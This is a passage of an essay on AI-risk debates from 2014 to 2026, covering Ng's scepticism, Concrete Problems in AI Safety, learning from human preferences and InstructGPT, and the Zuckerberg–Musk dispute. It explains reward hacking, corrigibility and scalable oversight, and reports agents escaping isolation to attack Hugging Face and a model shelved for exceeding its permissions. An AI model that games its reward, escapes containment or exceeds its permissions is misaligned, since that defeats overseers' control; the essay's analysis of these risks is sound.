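In the same update, Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, thought four of the projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising to him and would probably not have happened without the programme. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects might have gone ahead anyway, and so might eight projects by people in the effective altruism movement, which had been interested in AI risk for years. Dewey was not an independent judge, because he had helped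 FLI run the competition, and he had little confidence in these ratings because nobody had studied the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

Ng would have found some support in the funders' own documents. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) said the main risk was that the research "may simply turn out not to contribute usefully" to AI safety. It also said that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the grant winners, possibly because some strong applicants had withdrawn. The most useful safety research of the next few years was about deep learning, and most of it came from company laboratories.

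### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of problems that they thought others could start experimenting on at once. Three of them worked at Google Brain, which Ng had co-founded, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper dealt with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The researchers shared some of Ng's impatience with talk of superintelligence, which they said could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

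| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask people about every object, and throws out a lost phone with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
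| Distributional shift | It uses methods that it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first two are versions of the misspecified objective that worried Russell. In the third, the designers know what they want but cannot practically check for it often enough. The last two can happen even if the objective is perfect, because the robot is still learning or has learned in a setting unlike the one where it operates.

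An example with invented numbers shows why side effects are hard to prevent. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for the extra time it takes to go round a vase, so it breaks the vase. The designers cannot list everything that matters, so they might instead subtract 3 points for every object other than the box whose state changes. Breaking the vase now leaves 7 points, against 9 for going round it, so the robot goes round it.

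Amodei and colleagues described a penalty for robots that change their surroundings, along with two faults in it. If the penalty compares the room with how it looked at the start, the robot loses points when somebody else moves a chair, so it has an incentive to put the chair back or keep people away from the furniture. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing removes that incentive, but it is not always clear what doing nothing means. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may do more damage than one that carries on. Amodei and colleagues said that practical systems able to avoid side effects in general were still a long way off.

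The early safety work solved none of the five problems, but it gave researchers something to test. In late 2017, *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced a set of small simulated worlds, each built around one such problem. Two standard learning programs scored well on the reward they could see but failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, since neither program had any way to deal with the problem.

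Distributional shift was already a problem in Ng's own field. A speech-recognition system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often remains very confident in its mistakes. Some of the six authors had seen this themselves, and Dario Amodei had worked on speech recognition in Ng's laboratory at Baidu. Ng could fairly reply that fixing such faults is ordinary engineering, which he never called unproductive. But by 2016 many safety researchers were proposing ordinary engineering, so this reply makes his disagreement with them much smaller.

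### Learning from comparisons

Amodei and another of the six, Paul Christiano, then worked with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind on a way to give a machine an objective that nobody can write down. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. OpenAI's boat-racing program had learned this way.

Most people can recognise a backflip, but few could define one as a formula for the joint angles of a robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore had people judge the robot's attempts. Three things happen at the same time:

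1. A simulated robot moves about, and its program adjusts itself to earn more reward. The reward comes from a second neural network, the reward model, which at first knows nothing.
2. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or say that the clips are impossible to compare.
3. The reward model adjusts its weights so that its scores predict the person's choices.

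If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will choose the first with probability e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as with the Elo ratings of chess players. If R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 2, the probability is about 73%.

The penalty is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Reducing the total penalty over hundreds of comparisons raises the scores of whatever people like. The researchers also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because even an attentive judge sometimes presses the wrong button.

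A simulated hopping robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. On eight standard robot tasks that already had a proper reward, a program trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained on the reward itself. Video games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of the seven games but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36.

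Training a reward model on human comparisons did not get rid of misspecified objectives, because the reward model can be wrong too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the machine learns.

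### InstructGPT

Five years later OpenAI used the same method to make language models follow instructions. Its model GPT-3 only predicted the next word, so it might continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate, and then to rank several of the model's own answers to the same request. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

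In the best-known result, the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training with a few tens of thousands of requests and some human judgement had pleased users more than making the model over a hundred times bigger. When both models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

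InstructGPT was somewhat safer than GPT-3. In tasks that called for using only information from a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on tests for bias. It still invented facts and could miss a false assumption in a question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched the model to the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values more broadly. Contractors who had taken no part in the training liked the answers about as much as those who had, but OpenAI had hired both groups.

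OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several later methods that simplified the procedure. One, Direct Preference Optimization, uses the formula for choosing between two clips to adjust the language model without a separate reward model. Another needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer.

Developers still use people's preferences in 2026, but they rely on them less exclusively. AI models now make many of the comparisons, often by following written principles, and developers also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Preferences matter most where a computer can't check the answer, such as in judging whether a reply is tactful or whether to refuse a request.

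### What supports Ng

Ng had said that human-level AI would need ideas that nobody had yet, and this safety method also depended on later advances. Researchers had been teaching machines from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, but only on simple tasks, and often with features chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues said that their main contribution was to make the idea work with deep learning. They trained the simulated robots with an algorithm published in 2015 and the game-playing programs with one from 2016. InstructGPT was built on GPT-3, which dates from 2020. A researcher who had the right idea in 2014 could not have used it to teach a simulated robot the backflip, let alone to train a chatbot.

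The wait lasted only two or three years, though, and the people best placed to use the new tools had started thinking about the problem before the tools arrived. Ng himself had contributed to the subject in 2000, when he and Russell published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward by watching someone do the task well. Christiano and colleagues cited it as a good approach for tasks that people can demonstrate, but people cannot demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot.

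The more abstract research supports Ng's position better. FLI also funded a MIRI project to build simplified mathematical models of very capable machines. One aim was to describe a "corrigible" agent, which would have no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. MIRI compared this research to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived an equation for rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could reach space. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and noted that little of it so far applied to modern machine learning.

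At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the main lines of work it had started in 2017. Those projects were newer than the work FLI had paid for, so their limited progress is not direct evidence of what the grant achieved. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought technical research was very unlikely to make superintelligence safe in time. It thought the problem was too hard for the time available, whereas Ng had thought it was too early to begin. No major AI company trains its models with a method that came out of MIRI's mathematics, although researchers do use the word "corrigible" and test whether models resist being switched off.

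### Did it speed up AI, and would it have happened anyway?

Some people who worry about superintelligence think safety researchers did harm by developing learning from preferences, because it helped bring forward the machines they feared. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and InstructGPT showed how to fix that at little cost. ChatGPT then brought in enormous investment and set off a race between companies.

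Christiano defended his work against this criticism in January 2023. He argued that companies would soon have found another way to make language models useful, so holding the method back would have gained little time. The InstructGPT paper offers some evidence for this. Other researchers had already trained language models to follow instructions by using public collections of exercises, without human rankings. OpenAI compared InstructGPT and its own versions of two such models with a model that had only imitated the contractors' answers. InstructGPT won 73% of the time, and the other two won 27% and 30%. The test requests came largely from users of OpenAI's own software, which probably favoured InstructGPT. A weaker way of getting a language model to follow instructions was therefore available without the safety researchers, and companies had good reason to improve it.

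If somebody would soon have made chatbots obedient for commercial reasons anyway, the safety researchers who did it first deserve less of both the blame for ChatGPT's success and the credit for its good behaviour.

Worry about superintelligence played a part. The 2017 paper lists concern about machines with the wrong objectives among its reasons and cites Bostrom and Russell, and OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT. How much Musk's money contributed is less clear. Christiano received $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a project on making a machine act as a human operator would have wanted had the operator been involved. *Concrete Problems* acknowledges that grant, but the 2017 paper thanks only OpenAI and DeepMind for support. Amodei had helped choose the grant winners on the review panel, so the programme may have mattered most by bringing such people together. Preference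 training for language models would most likely have arrived without any of them, perhaps a few years later and with less attention to honesty and harm.

### Safety methods in 2026

AI companies now combine several methods. They train models on preferences and written principles, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and add filters that block some requests. They run agents in closed test environments and use other programs to monitor them. Ng's objection that nobody would know where to begin no longer applies to these methods, but they fail often enough to worry the companies themselves.

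In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested that isolating a machine from its reward signal might help prevent reward hacking, but warned that careful engineering would not catch every bug. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, got out and attacked Hugging Face. This was apparently reward hacking on a much larger scale than the 2016 example of a cleaning robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing messes.

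In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions. The tests allowed OpenAI to find this fault before release. OpenAI had been refining ways to make models do as people ask for longer than almost anyone, but its training had still not prevented the fault.

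Scalable oversight has become harder as AI systems have improved. In 2017, contractors needed three to five seconds to choose between two clips of a robot, and they could see everything that mattered. An agent that works for hours on a large program may write thousands of lines of code, and a person who approves them after a quick look is rewarding code that looks right, whether or not it is. Developers can have another model check the work, but then they need a way to know whether that model is reliable.

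## Zuckerberg against Musk: does warning do harm?

Brooks and Ng mostly thought that worrying about superintelligence was a waste of time. Zuckerberg made the more serious charge that people who spread the fear could hold back technology that would save lives, and in July 2017 he called them irresponsible. By then he and Musk had been disagreeing for almost three years.

### From the dinner to the broadcast

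Musk did not change his mind at the dinner of 19 November 2014. LeCun later told Metz that Musk said at the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so this account depends on LeCun, who worked for Zuckerberg. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of leading AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The request did not contradict his warning, because software that steers a car is a long way from superintelligence, but it showed that he did not want AI research to stop.

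Zuckerberg made his first public remarks on the subject, which were short, in a Facebook Q&A on 30 June 2015. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the killer robot in the *Terminator* films, asked him whether the machines would win, and he said no, according to Palermo's *Mark Zuckerberg, Stephen Hawking & the 'Terminator' Talk Science*. He also said that Facebook wanted to build systems "better than humans at our primary senses", such as sight and hearing, according to City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg’s Q+A with Stephen Hawking and the Terminator Arnold Schwarzenegger*.

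On 3 January 2016, Zuckerberg announced that he would spend part of the year programming an assistant to run his house. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper* (Smith, 2016) quotes his reply to commenters on the post. He wrote that some people "fear-monger about how AI is a huge danger", but that this seemed "far-fetched" to him and much less likely than a disaster caused by disease or violence. He told a follower who asked him not to accidentally create Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, that he would be careful.

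In February Zuckerberg told the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona, that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) reports that he described the AI of the time as pattern recognition, which could keep a car in its lane or diagnose skin cancer.

Zuckerberg made his fullest early statement in an interview in Berlin with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. Welt am Sonntag printed it on 28 February, according to CNNMoney's *Mark Zuckerberg is 'very concerned' about ISIS threats* (2016). Zuckerberg thought Musk's fears were rather hysterical. According to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, he expected machines to go on serving people "unless we really mess something up", and said that computers beat people at chess because someone designed them to. That is true of Deep Blue, but a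 month earlier Google's DeepMind had presented AlphaGo, which had learned much of its skill at the board game Go by playing against itself.

Zuckerberg also compared people who feared AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that aeroplanes might one day crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built a plane if they had put safety first.

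In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" and asked for regulation. He said that he had seen "the very cutting edge AI", as the magazine Dazed quotes him, and that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* dates the speech to June, but Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, correctly dates it to July.

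He also gave them a much better example, similar to one he had used in a documentary by Werner Herzog. An investment fund tells its AI to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI buys shares in arms manufacturers, bets against companies that sell consumer goods, and starts a war. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, presents this as a story about the unethical use of AI, but it is really about a misspecified objective, since nobody at the fund wanted a war and they forgot to rule one out.

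On 23 July Zuckerberg was taking questions in a live broadcast on Facebook when a viewer asked about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg replied that he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called such warnings "really negative" and "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

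That evening Zuckerberg posted about what AI could do for health care and driving, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a leading computer-vision conference. Vanian took this as a reply to the word "limited". Musk's insult did not address the argument about lives. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, later told Metz he considered both men's views extreme.

### The argument from lives saved

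Shead, in *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI*, gives the longest version of what Zuckerberg said in the broadcast. People who argue against AI, he said, are arguing against safer cars and against better diagnosis for the sick. He found it "really questionable" that anyone wanted to slow the technology down. Together with the remark about aeroplanes, this makes an argument with three premises:

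1. AI will soon save many lives, mainly on the roads and in medicine.
2. Public alarm slows AI down.
3. Developers can correct faults as they appear, so going slower adds little safety.

If all three premises are true, alarm leads to deaths in crashes that a computer would have avoided and from cancers that it would have spotted. Unlike Brooks's and Ng's arguments, Zuckerberg's did not depend on superintelligence being centuries away. Someone who expected it in 40 years could accept all three premises and agree with him.

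Musk used the same reasoning about his own products. In October 2016 he told journalists that if a negative article put someone off using a self-driving car, "you're killing people". Metz reports that in 2018, after two fatal crashes involving Teslas with their driving software on, Musk again scolded the press for ignoring the deaths that such software could prevent. He evidently agreed with Zuckerberg that people can die when alarm holds back a useful technology. But he thought superintelligence was a different kind of technology from a self-driving car, while Zuckerberg treated both as "AI".

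The main unfairness in the broadcast is that it treated Musk's warnings as an argument against safer cars. Musk had asked for regulation, paid for safety research and hired AI engineers. In January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California, he said that people were heading for "either superintelligence or civilization ending". The version of Zuckerberg's worry that deserves an answer is that a regulator could write a rule about superintelligence so badly that it also covered cars and medical scanners.

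### How soon did the benefits come?

Axios (2017) quotes Zuckerberg as promising "so many improvements in the quality of our lives" within five to ten years, or between mid-2022 and mid-2027.

Zuckerberg has a good case in medicine. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that most needed only one radiologist. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that screening with the software found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Finding more cancers does not always save more lives, since some tumours would never have caused harm, but this is the kind of benefit Zuckerberg had predicted.

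Progress on self-driving cars has been slower. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. They estimated in 2025 that the cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Waymo was assessing its own product, though it published its data and method.

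Even so, the number of lives saved by then was tiny. American drivers kill roughly 1.25 people per 100 million miles, so they would have caused about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's total over several years was less than 1/50,000 of that. Zuckerberg was right that computers could drive more safely than people, but like the company heads whose promises Brooks collected, he was too optimistic about how soon this would noticeably reduce deaths.

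### Did the warnings slow anything down?

People can die when fear holds back a technology. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the German government sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations, and coal replaced much of their output. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the dirtier air killed about 1,100 more people a year. Zuckerberg had reason to worry that fear of AI could do similar harm.

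There is little sign, however, that the warnings of 2014 and 2015 did harm by slowing AI. They could have done so by frightening off investors, researchers, legislators or customers. But throughout those years, investment rose, researchers kept joining the field, and no major government restricted research into more capable AI.

The clearest effect of the warnings was to speed up AI development rather than slow it. In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI, with promises of $1 billion from backers who included Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. Its founders meant it as a protection against the danger, and according to Metz, it aimed to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race.

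In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, had done more than anyone else to speed up work on human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the idea and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wanted the opposite, but telling ambitious people that a machine could become the most powerful thing on Earth is likely to make some of them want to build it. If the early warnings did harm, it was more likely by hastening superintelligence than by delaying medical software.

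Customers did become afraid of self-driving cars, but talk of superintelligence does not seem to be the reason. The share of drivers who told the American motoring association AAA that they would be too frightened to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between the two surveys, Uber suspended its tests after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a man died in a Tesla in California. In October 2023 California withdrew the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman in San Francisco. General Motors gave up on the taxi service the following year.

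So accidents, much more than warnings, delayed the safer cars that Zuckerberg wanted. Finding those faults earlier would have helped bring the cars to market sooner, which is a reason to doubt that safety and speed are always opposed.

### What a delay would have to achieve

If warnings did delay all AI by a year, whether the delay was worth it depends on how many lives AI would have saved in that year (L) and how much the extra time reduced the probability that AI kills everyone (r). With about 8 billion people alive, the delay saves r × 8 billion lives on average, so it saves more lives than it loses if r is greater than L ÷ 8 billion.

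| Lives that AI would save in a year, L | What that would mean | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | Half of all road deaths worldwide | 0.0075%, or 1 in 13,000 |
| 6 million | A tenth of deaths from all causes | 0.075%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| 30 million | Half of deaths from all causes | 0.375%, or 1 in 270 |

These thresholds are low, and would be even lower if the sum included people not yet born. Anyone who thinks the danger is real, and that a year of safety work would noticeably reduce it, should therefore accept the delay even if AI brings large medical benefits. Those benefits alone are not enough to support Zuckerberg's argument, which also depends on his claim from January 2016 that the danger is "far-fetched".

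The sum should not persuade a sceptic either, because nobody knows how to measure r. It could be zero, if researchers can learn nothing useful until the dangerous machines exist, as Ng believed. It could even be negative, if careful developers stop for a year and careless ones do not. Since the thresholds are so low, a person could also use the same sum to justify blocking almost any invention by imagining a small chance that it ends the world. People who want a delay have to give some evidence that the chance is real and that the delay would reduce it.

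Most of the people who gave warnings in 2014 and 2015 were not asking for a delay. The four scientists in The Independent, for example, wanted research. Safety research done alongside other work takes money and some talented people's time, but it doesn't delay safer cars.

### Can people fix the faults afterwards?

Tegmark's objection to learning from mistakes also applies to Zuckerberg's aeroplane comparison. The comparison is appealing because planes did become safe as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers and airlines learned from them, but there might be no second attempt with superintelligence.

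The physicists of the Manhattan Project also had to be right the first time. Before testing the first atomic bomb in July 1945, they calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. They could calculate this because they understood the relevant physics. Nobody in 2016 could have made a similar calculation about superintelligence, which is a reason for caution but also for doubting that an early answer was available.

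The history of flight does not quite support Zuckerberg either. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, died in a crash in 1896. The Wright brothers concluded that control, a large part of safety, was the unsolved problem, and they spent about three years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests before they built a plane with an engine in 1903.

Facebook's software is a fairer test of the premise. It uses machine learning to choose what each person sees, and engineers can alter it at any time. In April 2018 Congress questioned Zuckerberg for two days about privacy and about false information on Facebook before the 2016 election. He said the company would use more AI to deal with such problems. He also said, in testimony Metz quotes, that many AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and called this a central question for the next decade or more. In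 November 2018 Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven out more than 700,000 Rohingya the year before. The company could correct its software, but it noticed the problem late and could not undo the harm.

A model is even harder to correct once a company has published its weights. Meta, Facebook's parent company, did this with its Llama language models. Anyone could download a copy, and Meta could not repair or recall the copies. In a 2025 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg was still pleased with the approach, saying it had been "a very good year for open source overall". He has argued that published models are safer because more people can find their faults. That is often true of ordinary software, where users install the repaired version, but a person who wants to misuse a language model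 has no reason to install a repaired one.

### Fear-mongering and lost jobs

Brooks had made a related charge in November 2014. In the essay that Robohub reprinted, he wrote that worrying about AI that is intentionally evil is "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time. He did not identify anyone whom the fear had harmed. The charge fits Musk's remarks about demons and robots in the street, which were frightening, explained very little, and encouraged the confusion of danger with malice that Brooks was complaining about. It fits Russell's warnings less well, because they neither frightened people without explaining the danger nor encouraged that confusion.

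Ng expected software to take over many jobs, and he thought that talk of evil robots distracted governments and companies from the people who would lose those jobs and need help to retrain. He had a financial interest in retraining, as a co-founder of a company that offers courses, but the problem was real regardless.

The same person can worry about both job losses and superintelligence. Gates mentioned both in one Reddit answer, and the Future of Life Institute set aside part of Musk's donation for economics and policy. But ministers and journalists have limited time, so an alarming story about superintelligence could still crowd out a duller one about jobs.

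In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. Two months later it published another report, entirely about automation and the economy. These reports suggest that policy makers in Washington were doing roughly what Ng wanted, despite his complaint about a "phantom".

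Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, in which participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophe, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case.

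This is good evidence against the simplest form of Ng's complaint. But seeing a few headlines in a survey is different from seeing years of news coverage, and people answering a questionnaire can worry about one thing without worrying less about another. Legislators have limited time, and a month spent on one bill is not available for others. Ng's point could still hold for them, although nobody seems to have shown that it does.

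### What Zuckerberg and Musk did next

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came from the same institute that had received his gift. That month he also founded an AI company, xAI, which built some of the largest data centres in the world and released the Grok language models, including Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026.

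A month later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, by then the head of the AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Musk replied, "Dario is right," but this reply did not commit his own company to anything. Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

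Musk's warnings about AI have changed little since 2014, though he now builds it himself. His position is less inconsistent than it looks, because a person can believe both that everyone should slow down and that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else. But every company head can say the same, and by starting another company he gave the rest one more rival to fear.

Zuckerberg's position shifted further. In September 2023 he and Musk attended a private meeting on AI at the US Senate. Senator Chuck Schumer, who convened it, said that everyone in the room raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing the technology. In 2025 Zuckerberg set up a division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and spent heavily to hire researchers for it. That July he published a letter, "Personal Superintelligence", saying that superintelligence was "now in sight". He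 wanted to give everyone a machine that would help them pursue their own aims, and he contrasted this with companies that hoped to automate all valuable work. He also acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. According to the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

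| Zuckerberg's claim | 2015 to 2017 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How near superintelligence is | People are "nowhere near" understanding intelligence | It is "now in sight" |
| Whether it brings new dangers | The danger is "far-fetched" | It brings "novel safety concerns" |
| When to deal with safety | People built planes first and made them safe later | Meta held back a model before release |
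| Whether the whole field should slow down | The idea is "really questionable" | A general slowdown is unnecessary |
| What AI will do for people | Save lives on the roads and in hospitals | Help each person pursue their own aims |

The first three rows show real changes, though the third is smaller than it looks, because even in the 2017 broadcast Zuckerberg said that people must be careful about what they build and how. The change in the first row reflects companies' discovery that they could build very capable systems while scientists still did not understand intelligence, as his 2018 testimony to Congress partly suggests.

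Zuckerberg still opposes slowing the whole field, but the reason he gave in 2016 no longer supports that position as well. If the danger is far-fetched, a general slowdown would lead to deaths for no benefit. If superintelligence is in sight and brings its own dangers, somebody has to decide how fast to go, and he now appears to think that each company can decide for itself. Meta's delay is some evidence that a company will slow down voluntarily. But the delay protected people only from Meta's model, and a rival could have released a similar one that week.

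## Whose judgement counts? Builders, outsiders and surveys

In July 2017 Musk said that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited, a complaint others had already made about Musk himself. Early in 2015 Popular Science wrote that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Fusion introduced Ng as someone who, unlike Musk and Hawking, built AI systems for a living. That May the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), that as far as he knew Musk, Hawking and Gates had not worked substantially with AI. He then quoted people who had, beginning with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, who thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy.

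The argument is that the people who build a technology understand it best, and that these people are not worried. Whether the first claim is true depends on what one wants to know about the technology, and the second can be checked by counting how many builders are worried.

### What builders know

People who build AI systems know what the present ones cannot do. Ng had seen how much data a speech recogniser needs, and Brooks knew how little Baxter understood about the person standing next to it. Neither was likely to mistake a good demonstration for general ability, as journalists often did. Brooks and Ng deserved more trust than Hawking on what the AI systems of the time could do.

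Knowing the limits of today's machines helps much less with predicting when those limits will disappear. On 27 January 2016 Google's DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at Go, five games to none. Leading researchers had expected this to take another decade. According to Metz, LeCun, whose own laboratory was working on a Go program, had said two weeks before the announcement that such a machine was unlikely to exist, when the match was already some months past. This is only one case, and hardly any outsiders did better, but LeCun was judging whether a machine in his own field already existed, which is much easier than forecasting superintelligence.

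The effects of such a machine would also depend on things that engineers do not study, such as how companies behave when a rival is ahead. Physicists do not study them either, so the builders were right that Hawking's reputation added little to his warning. They could not discount Russell's reputation in the same way, because he had co-written the textbook many of their students learned from.

Both sides had something to gain. Brooks sold robots, and Ng and LeCun worked for companies that wanted the public to welcome AI. LeCun had also worried about research budgets. In 2013 he wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", because funders withdrew when the promised machines did not appear. Bostrom, meanwhile, had a book to sell, MIRI lived on donations from people who shared its fears, and Musk was an investor in AI. An AI company can also profit from calling its product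 dangerous, since that implies the product is powerful. These interests do not prove anyone wrong, but they are a reason to look at the arguments themselves.

In a discussion with his readers, Alexander noted that some people dismissed worried outsiders as ignorant, while others dismissed worried AI researchers as biased, because people who expect great things of AI are more likely to study it. Either objection may be fair, but anyone who makes both has rejected every warning in advance, whoever gives it.

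### The open letter and Alexander's list

Some builders may have been more worried than the articles about calm experts suggested. In January 2015, before most of those articles appeared, many builders signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that helped persuade Musk to pay for safety research. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January, and the total number of signatories later passed 8,000.

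The letter is mild. It says that AI is progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge, and that researchers should therefore work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. It says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". A month later Ng told Fusion that he did not know of any such directions. The letter mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, so a signature on it is evidence of support for research but not of fear.

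The institute's list of prominent signatories includes LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning. It also includes the president of the main American AI society, the research directors of Google and Microsoft, and Etzioni. Brooks and Ng are not on that list, although either could be among the thousands of other signatories.

Alexander answered Naam and the magazines in May 2015. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* names ten living researchers, along with Alan Turing and Irving Good. All had made several strong statements that superintelligence would arrive soon or be extremely dangerous. Alexander included only professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists in industry. Besides Russell, he listed Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and David McAllester,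 who had influenced the algorithms behind Deep Blue. McAllester thought that machines able to design better versions of themselves were inevitable and would be "incredibly dangerous", though he expected the early stages of general AI to be safe.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and as much a builder as Brooks, expected a boom in AI around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress, and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He was right about the boom.

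The list mixes people who feared superintelligence with people who only expected it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, thought machines would replace us by about 2050 and liked the idea. Alexander also searched for researchers with strong views, so the list cannot show how common those views were, though it does refute the claim that no real AI researcher held them.

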